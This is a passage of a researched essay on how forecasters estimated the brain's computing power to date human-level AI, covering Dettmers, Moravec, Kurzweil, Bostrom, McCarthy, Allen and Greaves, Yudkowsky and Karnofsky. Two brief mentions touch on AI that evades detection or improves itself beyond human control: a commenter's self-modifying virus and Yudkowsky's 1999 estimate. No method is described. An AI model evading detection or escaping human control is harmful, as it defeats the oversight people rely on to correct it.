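Dettmers also argued that success would confirm the promise of better algorithms, but no amount of failure could refute it. That is a fair complaint about a promise with no deadline. But his own forecast depends on nobody finding a method this century that needs much less computing power, and he cannot establish that by showing that the opposite is hard to disprove. Another commenter, Tor Økland Barstad, made a similar point. He said it might be unreasonable to insist that people will beat the brain's algorithms, but it was clearly unreasonable to be confident that they will not.

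The AI researcher Yann LeCun had compared the problem to flight, since aeroplanes work on simpler principles than birds. Dettmers saw some truth in this and accepted that engineers need not copy every detail, but he wrote that the real question is where to draw the line. He did not show that his own line, which included dendritic spikes and excluded proteins, was the right one for building an intelligent machine.

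### Objections to the numbers

Readers found problems with Dettmers's formula soon after he published it. In 2015 Witali Dunin-Barkowski objected that it assigned each granule cell about 10¹⁰ operations a second. Granule cells can fire up to 500 times a second but rarely do, and he put the average at around ten. With about 505 connections per cell, that makes roughly 5,000 operations a second. He also corrected some of the biology, and Dettmers acknowledged errors and promised to fix them.

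The correction is right about granule cells but barely changes the total, because the Purkinje cells alone account for 5 × 10²⁰. Lowering the rate for every neuron from 200 times a second to Carlsmith's upper figure of once a second has a larger effect, reducing the estimate to 5.4 × 10¹⁸ and bringing the 2053 date forward by 14 years. Byrnes instead read the 200 as the number of times a second that a simulation should update each neuron, and thought that number was about right.

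Critics in 2015 also questioned the weight Dettmers gave to the cerebellum, which he believed did almost all of the brain's computing. Jayeson Lee-Steere pointed out that people can have human-level intelligence without a cerebellum, or with only one half of the cortex. This is a good reason to doubt that AI needs an equivalent of the cerebellum, but leaving it out changes the date less than one might expect. Dettmers put about a quarter of the brain's neurons in the cerebrum, and at his average values, simulating those would still take 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

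Takayuki Muranushi noticed in 2015 that Dettmers's formula multiplied quantities that a program could handle one after another. If a computer stores the result of one stage before starting the next, the computation required for some stages can be added instead of multiplied. He separated the time steps this way and got 4.4 × 10¹⁹, about 24 times lower than Dettmers's figure. Another reader noted that the method works only if the stages are mathematically separable. Dettmers said he would look into the consequences and update the calculation.

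The most damaging objection is that the model multiplies synapses by branches. A later commenter, Herbert, asked why it repeated the work of every dendritic branch for every synapse. Each synapse directly affects the voltage only at its own location on one branch, so a simulator can add up the inputs first and then calculate how charge moves through the dendrites once per time step. Herbert noted that the amount of computation would then depend mainly on the number of synapses and the firing rate, which would bring the estimate close to Kurzweil's. Dettmers replied that the amount of computation in a convolution is the product of its dimensions. When Herbert pressed the point, Dettmers admitted that this was "problematic in my model" but said he needed the simplification to compare neurons with deep learning.

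Byrnes developed the same criticism in 2021 and acknowledged that he had drawn on earlier comments. He argued that the operations for synapses and branches should be added rather than multiplied, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 250. He also thought it unnecessary to combine five past states of every synapse with five past states of every branch. A program could instead keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it, which avoids most of that 25-fold increase. And at any moment most synapses have been silent for hundreds of milliseconds, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Altogether he thought Dettmers's figure was about 50,000 times too high.

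Dividing by 50,000 gives 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Byrnes asked readers not to treat this as his estimate, because he had corrected one model without endorsing any other. The change still shows how much Dettmers's dates depend on the disputed steps.

| Requirement (FLOP/s) | Doubling every 12.6 months | Every 1.8 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.075 × 10²¹, from Dettmers | 2037 | 2053 | 2078 |
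| 4.4 × 10¹⁹, from Muranushi | 2032 | 2044 | 2064 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶, after Byrnes's corrections | 2020 | 2024 | 2031 |

Even with the slowest growth that Dettmers considered, Byrnes's corrections bring the date forward by 47 years.

### Simulating a mechanism and doing its job

Corrections of this kind only reduce the computation the simulation needs. A more basic objection, like the one Moravec made to Sandberg, is that simulating a neuron can take far more computation than doing its job. Simulating a single transistor in full physical detail takes an enormous number of operations, but in a computer that transistor only switches on and off. Multiplying the operations needed to simulate one transistor by the number of transistors in a chip would give an absurdly high figure for the chip's computing power. Two later commenters, Mark Gubrud and Anton, made this argument against Dettmers.

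In 2015, a reader who posted as BitCuration complained that Dettmers's analysis was like explaining how a motherboard works at the level of electrons. Dettmers answered that electrons in a chip wander at random and carry no information, while cells actively control the flow of particles in dendrites. Another reader, Christopher Nguyen, pointed out that the currents in a transistor also depend on controlled differences in concentration. Dettmers conceded this but maintained that a chip doesn't use the details of how electrons move when it computes. That is true, but people know it only because they know what a chip is for. Nobody can yet say with the same confidence which movements in a dendrite matter.

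Dettmers could respond to this ignorance by saying that any of the details might be essential. In reply to Anton, he accepted the transistor argument as "quite right" and added that researchers can often remove 90 per cent of a trained network's parameters without loss. He still thought that a learning system might have to do a lot of seemingly useless processing to arrive at the useful part. This possibility is a reason for uncertainty about how much computing is needed, but it does not establish a minimum.

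Byrnes gave the example of oscillators. Some networks of neurons produce rhythms in ways so complicated that they have puzzled neuroscientists for generations, while a programmer can write a sine function in one line. He also doubted that the brain's learning method could depend on vast amounts of intricate detail. He thought it must rest on fairly general principles, because people can learn rocket engineering, which evolution never prepared them for. He described this as a clash of intuitions, not a rigorous argument.

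For these reasons, 10²¹ is not a lower bound on the computing needed for AI, or even for simulating the neurons Dettmers described. He acknowledged that brain simulators calculated how charged particles spread with Euler's method, which took much less computation and was accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution because it let a model learn, although he knew it took a lot of computation. Lee-Steere had identified the problem in 2015, when he wrote that the supposed lower bound rested on the assumption that every operation was essential all the time, with no other way to get the same result.

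The brain's energy use is a separate reason to think the figure is too high. Another commenter, Dirk Bruere, used Landauer's principle to calculate that the brain could perform at most about 10²² operations a second, and probably several orders of magnitude fewer. If the brain used ordinary computing, Dettmers's estimate would put it within a factor of seven of the limit that Carlsmith calculated. Including the processes Dettmers had omitted could easily take it past that limit.

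One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that Dettmers's model may still be useful for emulating a brain. His estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s falls between the two that emulation researchers gave in 2008, which were 10¹⁸ for modelling the firing of neurons and 10²² for modelling voltages and ion channels. Another reader thought Dettmers was overconfident but not necessarily wrong. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for AGI, and the middle half of their probability, between 3.9 × 10¹⁵ and 4.1 × 10²⁰, was entirely below Dettmers's minimum.

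### From late to impossible

By November 2017 Dettmers had become more pessimistic. He wrote under the post that AGI would take at least a century at the current rate of progress, and that he personally expected it to take much longer. He called this a lower bound too, which puts AGI no earlier than 2117. The earliest date in his original calculation was 2037, and he offered no new calculation to explain the difference.

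By 2021 Dettmers believed that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers. He expected them to improve by at most another factor of 100 before reaching limits such as the speed of light and heat removal. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that computers had already reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A hundredfold improvement would bring them to 10²⁰, a tenth of Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ for the brain. But if the requirement is close to 2 × 10¹⁶, computers had already passed it, and a limit on further growth would not rule out AGI. Another reader questioned whether the limit applied to large installations. He estimated that about a million specialised chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could supply 10²¹ without further improvement in silicon.

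Even if Dettmers had been right about all of this, weaker AI might still have been worth worrying about. In 2016 a commenter, Scott LeGrand, argued that a machine with the abilities of an octopus might be enough for a computer virus that kept changing itself to escape detection. He put the requirement at 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which computers would reach in about 2043 if computing power doubled every 1.8 years. Dettmers broadly agreed that specialised programs would come sooner, but thought that anything below human intelligence would only ever be a tool. Yet in another comment he predicted that "AI will dominate the world by 2035", while doubting that the machines would have any significant intelligence.

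## The view that sufficient hardware would arrive by the 2020s

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom compared computers with the brain, as Dettmers did, but they expected computers to match it by the 2020s. They disagreed with him mostly about the brain's computing power, which they estimated to be between ten thousand and ten million times lower than he did. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that difference alone brings the date forward by 20 to 35 years.

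### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec built robots that steered by sight, so he knew how much computing a program needs to find edges and movement in a picture. The retina does a similar job. It is a thin layer of about 100 million neurons at the back of the eye, and a million nerve fibres carry its results to the brain. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second and that a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

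10⁶ detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina by volume, so he multiplied again:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

This gives each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed that efficient programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do.

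The second multiplication, from retina to brain, is the weaker one. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold. In the 1998 commentary by Hanson and others, Sandberg also counted neurons and found 1,000 to 10,000 times as many in the brain as in the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low, but by his neuron counts it would be too high.

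Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and a very different one could have seemed just as plausible. His estimate for the brain has still held up reasonably well, since it lies within the range that Carlsmith reached by other methods.

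### How Moravec's dates moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his forecasts had changed over thirty years. The last row of the table comes from an article he wrote for Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), which went online in 2009.

| Time of the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
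| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s, or about 2030 |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | A home computer | 2028 to 2038 |

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold, which at 18 months per doubling explains about ten years of the delay. The budget he assumed fell from billions of dollars to $1,000, a factor of more than a million, which explains at least 30 years. His predicted dates therefore moved later mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a large machine, not because chips improved more slowly than he had expected.

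By 1998 Moravec thought it absurd to tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions were available. Grace could not make sense of his $1,000 threshold, because she calculated that a machine at that price, used 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost about 16 cents an hour, while its work could earn several hundred times more. Another objection comes from Moravec's own paper, in which he predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the training, and that the makers would then copy the results into many robots. If one expensive machine can train software for millions of customers, it no longer has to compete with a single worker on price. AI companies now justify the cost of training in much the same way.

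His forecast also required computing power to keep growing for three decades, and engineers were already warning that it would not. Moravec pointed out that they had said so before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, many wrote that heat, impurities and the wavelength of light would soon stop further progress. Manufacturers solved these problems, and progress sped up. In 1996, new articles warned about electrons tunnelling out of transistors and about factories that cost nearly $1 billion. Dettmers listed both worries in 2015, when a factory cost $9 billion. Moravec argued that research laboratories had already developed solutions by the time the industry needed them. The history supports him, although it does not show that every later limit will be overcome.

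### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec also used computing power to explain why AI had made so little progress. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) attributes this to researchers spending less on each machine, which offset the growth in computing power per dollar. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later.

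Few AI researchers saw a lack of computing power as the problem. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, held that existing computers were powerful enough. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec argued that they were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match people at tasks such as seeing. A simple operation on a million-point picture took at least 160 seconds on the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, and he estimated that human vision performs 10,000 such operations every second. He thought researchers were wasting their effort on clever shortcuts that might not exist, when a faster machine would let them try the obvious methods and improve on them.

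After 1990 the price of a research computer stopped falling and its power rose instead, to 10 MIPS in 1993 and more than 100 in 1997. Programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cars across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Computer chess had avoided this stall because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Over forty years, the number of move sequences that chess programs explored grew ten million times, and the programs improved from playing very badly to beating the world champion.

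Hanson, an economist, objected in 1998 that if progress depended on the power of each researcher's computer, funders could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each and the power they can afford doubles every year, so that each has 100 million MIPS in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have that power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He thought computing power determined how fast the field progressed under the conditions of the day, but not that it was all that mattered.

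Hanson also objected that Moravec had picked his examples from fields such as vision and speech, which many AI researchers avoided because they knew these fields needed a lot of computing. Those researchers had gone into fields where they thought the obstacle was knowledge, meaning the number of facts a program must contain, and Hanson questioned why faster computers would help there. Moravec partly conceded the point, answering that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

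Moravec was right that a shortage of computing held AI back for most of its history. In the 1980s, the Cyc project set out to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and its planners expected to need more than 100 million sentences of logic. Language models instead learn such knowledge by training on text, which takes an enormous amount of computing that early machines could not have supplied. Even if a 1-MIPS computer performed a floating-point operation with every instruction, it would need more than 300,000 years to train the image classifier ResNet-152, and nearly three hours to classify each picture afterwards. An undiscovered method that needs much less computing may exist, but the methods that eventually worked needed far more than was available for most of AI's history.

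### What Moravec predicted for 2010

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later criticised Moravec for predicting human-level AI in 2010. The date comes from a passage about hardware in Moravec's first book. He wrote there that a humanlike machine needs ten trillion operations a second. If computing kept improving at the same rate, he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030.

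Moravec's dates for AI itself were later. The publisher's description of *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) predicts human equivalence in machines within forty years, or by 2028. The book's opening sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988), says that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years". *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) predicted that the robots of 2000 to 2010 would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile "and the personality of a washing machine", and that humanlike reasoning would not arrive until 2030 to 2040. In a 1995 prediction archived by Elon University, Moravec said that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

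Readers at the time understood Moravec this way. In *Re: Moravec Interviewed by BBC*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied to a correspondent who gave Moravec's date as 2030 in the first book and 2040 in the second. Yudkowsky did not dispute either date, and joked that he had moved his own estimate from 2030 to 2020 to 2010, so it all balanced out.

Moravec rarely separated the arrival of the hardware from the arrival of AI, so his forecasts for the two are easy to confuse. In the preface to his second book (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, 1998), he wrote that *Mind Children* had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years. He expected AI when the hardware became cheap, and he did not expect a $10 million machine in 2010 to be cheap enough. His articles of the 1970s gave much earlier dates for AI, but only if someone paid for a crash programme, and nobody did.

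### Kurzweil and Bostrom

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and personal computers around 2020. Elsewhere in the essay he gave about 2023 as the date for a $1,000 machine. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005) he lowered the requirement to 10¹⁶ and said $1,000 would buy it by around 2020.

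Kurzweil's forecast differed from an ordinary extrapolation of Moore's law, which he expected to end by 2019. He believed that each computing technology improves exponentially, runs out of room and gives way to another, as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors. He also thought that the rate of growth was itself rising, because better computers help engineers design their successors and because spending on computing keeps increasing. He fitted a curve to 49 machines from the twentieth century:

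calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ in 2000, 10¹⁵ in 2020 and 10¹⁶ in 2023. Its doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2020, so the forecast fails if the doubling time stays constant.

Kurzweil said that powerful enough hardware was necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient. He expected the software to come mostly from copying the brain's design, using scanners whose resolution was improving exponentially. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the test by 2029. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted by AI Impacts, he expected machines to pass it by the end of the 2020s. A list of his predictions in Computerwoche gives 2030 as the date when machine intelligence matches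 the range and subtlety of human intelligence.

Bostrom took his lower estimate of 10¹⁴ from Moravec, so the two are not independent support for it. He got his upper estimate, 10¹⁷, by assuming that a machine must simulate every neuron individually. He also made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by 2012. He used this guess and his hardware dates to make a case for superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, by 2033. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to show there was a case for that date, and that he put the probability below 50 per cent.

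### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The table scores each forecast against its author's own estimate of the brain's computing power, whether or not that estimate was right. The 2020 figures for $1,000 are a tenth of the speed of a V100 chip, because the chip cost about $10,000.

| Forecast | Speed (operations per second) | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, $10 million supercomputer | 10¹³ | Before 2010 | Over 10¹³ for about $6 million in 2004 |
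| Moravec, $10,000 computer | 10¹³ | 2020 to 2030 | 10¹⁴ in 2020 |
| Moravec, $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | 10¹³ in 2020 |
| Bostrom, fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2005 |
| Bostrom, fastest supercomputer | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020 |
| Kurzweil, supercomputer | 2 × 10¹⁶ | By 2010 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ in early 2011 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 computer | 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | 10¹³ in 2020 |

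Moravec's forecast for 2010 came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed ten trillion operations a second. Both of Bostrom's forecasts also came true, partly because their ranges were wide.

In 2020, $1,000 bought a tenth of the computing power Moravec had specified. At the rate Grace had measured, with prices falling tenfold every four years, it would buy the full amount around 2024. Her conversion from MIPS to FLOP/s lowers the requirement to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and moves the date to about 2022. The comparison slightly favors Moravec because it uses a chip's top speed and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer, but his prediction allowed for any date in the 2020s.

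Moravec himself had lost some confidence by then. A home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS in 2008, while an AI program in 1998 had 500 MIPS available, which implies one doubling every 28 months. He had expected one a year, so he allowed another 20 or 30 years. Grace found no sign of a slowdown when she checked prices in 2015. Extending his old graph gave a price of about $1 for a billion FLOP/s, and she estimated the real price at $3, which put hardware only about two years behind schedule. They probably measured different things, since he quoted the speed of ordinary home computers and she looked for cheap computing of any kind. By her figures, renting enough hardware to match his estimate of the brain's computing power already cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that if he was right about the brain and hardware mattered far more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

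Kurzweil's forecasts were much less accurate. The fastest supercomputer of early 2011 ran at 2.57 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to schliz's Slashdot post *New Hardware Needed For Future Computational Brain*. This was about an eighth of what Kurzweil had expected by 2010, an error of around four years at the rate of progress then. His forecast for $1,000 computers was off by a factor of 1,000. Computing per dollar doubled about every 20 months from his curve's value for 2000 to the V100's price in 2020, without the acceleration the curve required. He had allowed for neural-network calculations being at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, but that does not make the forecast more accurate, because the V100 was already specialised for them.

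### How the AI forecasts turned out

The dates given in the main forecasts of human-level AI have not yet passed. *Mind Children* points to 2028, Kurzweil to 2029 or 2030, Bostrom's case to 2033 and Moravec's last article to 2040. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly given 2029 as the year by which AI will "do everything that any human being can do". This claim is much stronger than the one in his bet, which is only about conversation. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would meet the terms of the bet in time.

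Kurzweil can be wrong about the price of hardware by a factor of 1,000 and still have a good chance of winning his bet, because the price of a home computer turned out to matter little. Developers train AI on thousands of chips at once and rent the results to users. They also took a different route from the one he described. The Computerwoche list predicted that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025, which did not happen. Bostrom likewise expected the software to come from neuroscience, and he thought that backpropagation, then the usual way to train neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers went on to use it to train networks with billions of parameters. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, these forecasters will have predicted the date correctly, though partly for the wrong reasons.

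Most of Moravec's short-term forecasts about robots have failed. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. They would clean bathrooms, tune up cars and cook gourmet meals, and he thought a computer of about 1,000 MIPS would be enough to run one. In 1998 he still expected multipurpose robots by 2010. In 2008 he kept that date but raised the requirement to 20,000 MIPS, when some high-end desktop computers already reached 50,000. The robots did not appear, even though the hardware was available. In the 2008 article he said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. The robots he forecast for 2010 needed only a lizard's abilities, a much lower bar, but computing power alone did not produce them on time.

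## The view that computing power was not the main obstacle

Some people had long held that computing power was not the main obstacle to AI, and the late arrival of Moravec's robots fits that view. Its supporters disagreed widely about when AI would arrive. John McCarthy, Moravec's old adviser, refused to give a date. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves expected a very long wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought nobody could calculate a date from the brain, but he suspected that AI would come sooner than the best-known calculation implied.

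### McCarthy and the missing ideas

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought the field lacked fundamental ideas, and Moravec recalls his joke that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Because such discoveries can't be scheduled, McCarthy thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. His answer in a set of slides was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He had once been more hopeful. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites Moravec's account that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

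McCarthy argued that if a program needs an enormous amount of computing to match a person, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. People divide a chess position into parts, analyse each part and then work out how the parts interact. Nobody had managed to program this, so Deep Blue instead used many millions of times as much computation as a human player. In Go, where dividing up the board matters more, programs were still very bad. McCarthy expected programmers who understood these mechanisms to build human-level chess programs that needed far less computing.

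Later chess programs partly support his view. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a much later program, Stockfish 8, which could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. Cheaper hardware therefore did more than better software to put the 1995 standard within reach, but no realistic amount of computing would have raised the old software to the standard of 2015.

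McCarthy's view of Go held up less well. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, combined search with neural networks that had learned from a very large number of games. Its programmers did not first have to work out how people divide the board.

Language models are stronger evidence against McCarthy's view. Their developers train them with backpropagation, which Bostrom was already discussing in 1998, but the computers of the time were far too slow. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed about 2,100 years to train it. The computers that AI researchers used in 1977 ran at about 1 MIPS. At one FLOP per instruction, one of them would take more than two days to produce a single token from a model with 10¹¹ parameters.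 McCarthy correctly expected that someone would eventually build a machine that improved itself by reading, but building it required computing power that nobody had in 1977.

Researchers also lacked ideas for using the computing power they had. At full speed, the supercomputer of 1997 could have trained the image classifier ResNet-152 in about 77 days, but nobody knew how to train such a deep network. Yudkowsky recalls that as late as 2007, making a network wider helped little and making it much deeper did not work at all. That year, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models, and its builders had no standard way to use the same computing power to make one better model.

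McCarthy may be right that some undiscovered program would be intelligent on a 1977 computer. Yudkowsky believes something similar, and imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer. But nobody has found such a program, and researchers who followed McCarthy had little reason to seek faster machines. In a reply hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec wrote that generations of students had absorbed McCarthy's attitude, though Moravec thought AI lacked computing power mainly because it lacked money.

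### The complexity brake

Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Greaves also thought that AI required further scientific understanding, but they were willing to say that it would take a long time to achieve. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) objected to Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity around 2045 because faster computers would only run existing software faster, and someone would still have to write much more capable software.

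AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get that software, all of which Allen and Greaves thought unlikely to succeed by 2045:

- **Understanding the brain.** Allen and Greaves argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. As The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them, understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".
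- **Copying a brain.** A detailed scan would not be enough without knowledge of how the parts behave. In an example from Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight.
- **Building an equivalent from scratch.** AI research seemed far from this and did not appear to be speeding up. They expected the complexity brake to slow it as well.

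They added that breakthroughs come irregularly, so a smooth curve like Moore's law is a poor model of science.

Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks (*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints part of his reply). The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for them. Most of the wiring must therefore repeat the same patterns, with experience adding the rest. A simple design can still be very hard to find. But AI developers now work in a similar way, writing a fairly compact learning program and letting training set billions of parameters.

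Kurzweil also observed that much of AI had already progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. Lincoln Cannon went further in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), denying that the Singularity required understanding at all. He expected scanners to let people simulate systems they did not understand. He was right that engineers could do without that understanding, but their results came from training and owed little to brain scans.

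Allen and Greaves wrongly assumed that someone must understand thinking before anyone can write software that thinks. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems could do tasks that take people hours and were close to managing a full day's work. Nobody had a deep theory of the mind at the time. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but it did not stop developers from training systems whose inner workings they could not explain.

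Their forecast is about 2045, so it has not failed yet. Like Loeb's, it was weak from the start because they gave no measure of how far AI had to go or how fast it was moving. AI Impacts noted that slow progress towards a distant goal does not show that people will fail to reach it by a particular date.

### Why Yudkowsky rejected brain comparisons

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay is a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, the last with Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, had used biological anchors (quantities taken from brains and evolution) to estimate when AI would arrive, with a median of around 2050. Yudkowsky thought the method was unsound whichever biological quantity a forecaster chose.

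His argument starts from what the date depends on. People can graph the available computing, C, and extend the line. They cannot graph their knowledge of how to build AI, K, or say how much computing AI requires at each level of knowledge. AI becomes possible in the first year t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

The arrival formula treats the requirement R as a fixed number. If R falls as knowledge grows, the formula gives dates that are too late. For example, if available computing doubles every 18 months and R halves every two and a half years, a millionfold gap closes in about 19 years instead of 30. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows the starting value of R or how it will fall, so even a perfect graph of computing is not enough to predict the date.

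Yudkowsky argued that forecasters can't use the brain to estimate how much computing power AI will need, because brains and chips compute in completely different ways. He compared this to their use of energy, which also differs completely. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. He argued that the comparison of computing power sounds better only because people know less about how brains compute.

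Choosing a different biological quantity does not solve this. As Yudkowsky remembers it, someone calculated around 2006 that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AI was far off. He thought the figure absurdly high as a guide to AI, because people would surely find a better method than repeating evolution. Cotra's estimate used the computation needed to train a large neural network, and Yudkowsky thought future researchers would improve on that method too.

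Yudkowsky rejected the brain as a guide to when AI would arrive, but he was confident that a machine could match it with fewer operations. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another, and for some tasks this takes far fewer operations in total. Yudkowsky also estimated that the brain uses half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computing. This is weaker evidence that fewer operations would be enough, because the brain could waste energy on each operation and still need few of them. But it does count against Dettmers's view that evolution left little room for improvement.

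These claims seem to conflict, and in the essay Open Philanthropy's character asks how an estimate can be irrelevant to the date and also predictably too late. Yudkowsky admits that the objection is partly fair. He replies that he learns almost nothing from the biological calculation, and that 2050 looks too late to him because of his own view of how AI develops. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that he had given the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

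Yudkowsky did not think this uncertainty was a reason to relax. Placing the median date for AI 50,000 years away implies near-certainty that it will not arrive in the next thousand years, even though the estimate may sound humble. He recommended plans that would work with two years' warning or less. He had some reason to be cautious about dates, since in 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that could improve itself beyond human control.

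### Bounding a date instead of pinpointing it

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted many of the criticisms of Cotra's method but still found it useful. He agreed that she had treated computing power as the only major obstacle and had assumed a crude form of training by trial and error, and he did not expect anyone to build AI that way. Cotra had left out influences that were almost certain to matter, whereas climate scientists try to include every major influence on the temperature.

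Karnofsky argued that the calculation could still indicate the latest date by which AI was likely to arrive, because people who can afford a crude and expensive method by some year will probably have used it or found a cheaper one by about then. Cotra's figures implied that developers could afford to train models ten times the size of the brain on very demanding tasks by 2060, and could afford as much computation as all the animals in history had performed by 2100. Karnofsky combined this with his own judgement about the other obstacles to give probabilities for transformative AI, meaning AI that automates enough scientific and technical work to transform the world.

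| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The bound depends on the compute-intensive method working, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

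### How the two positions have fared

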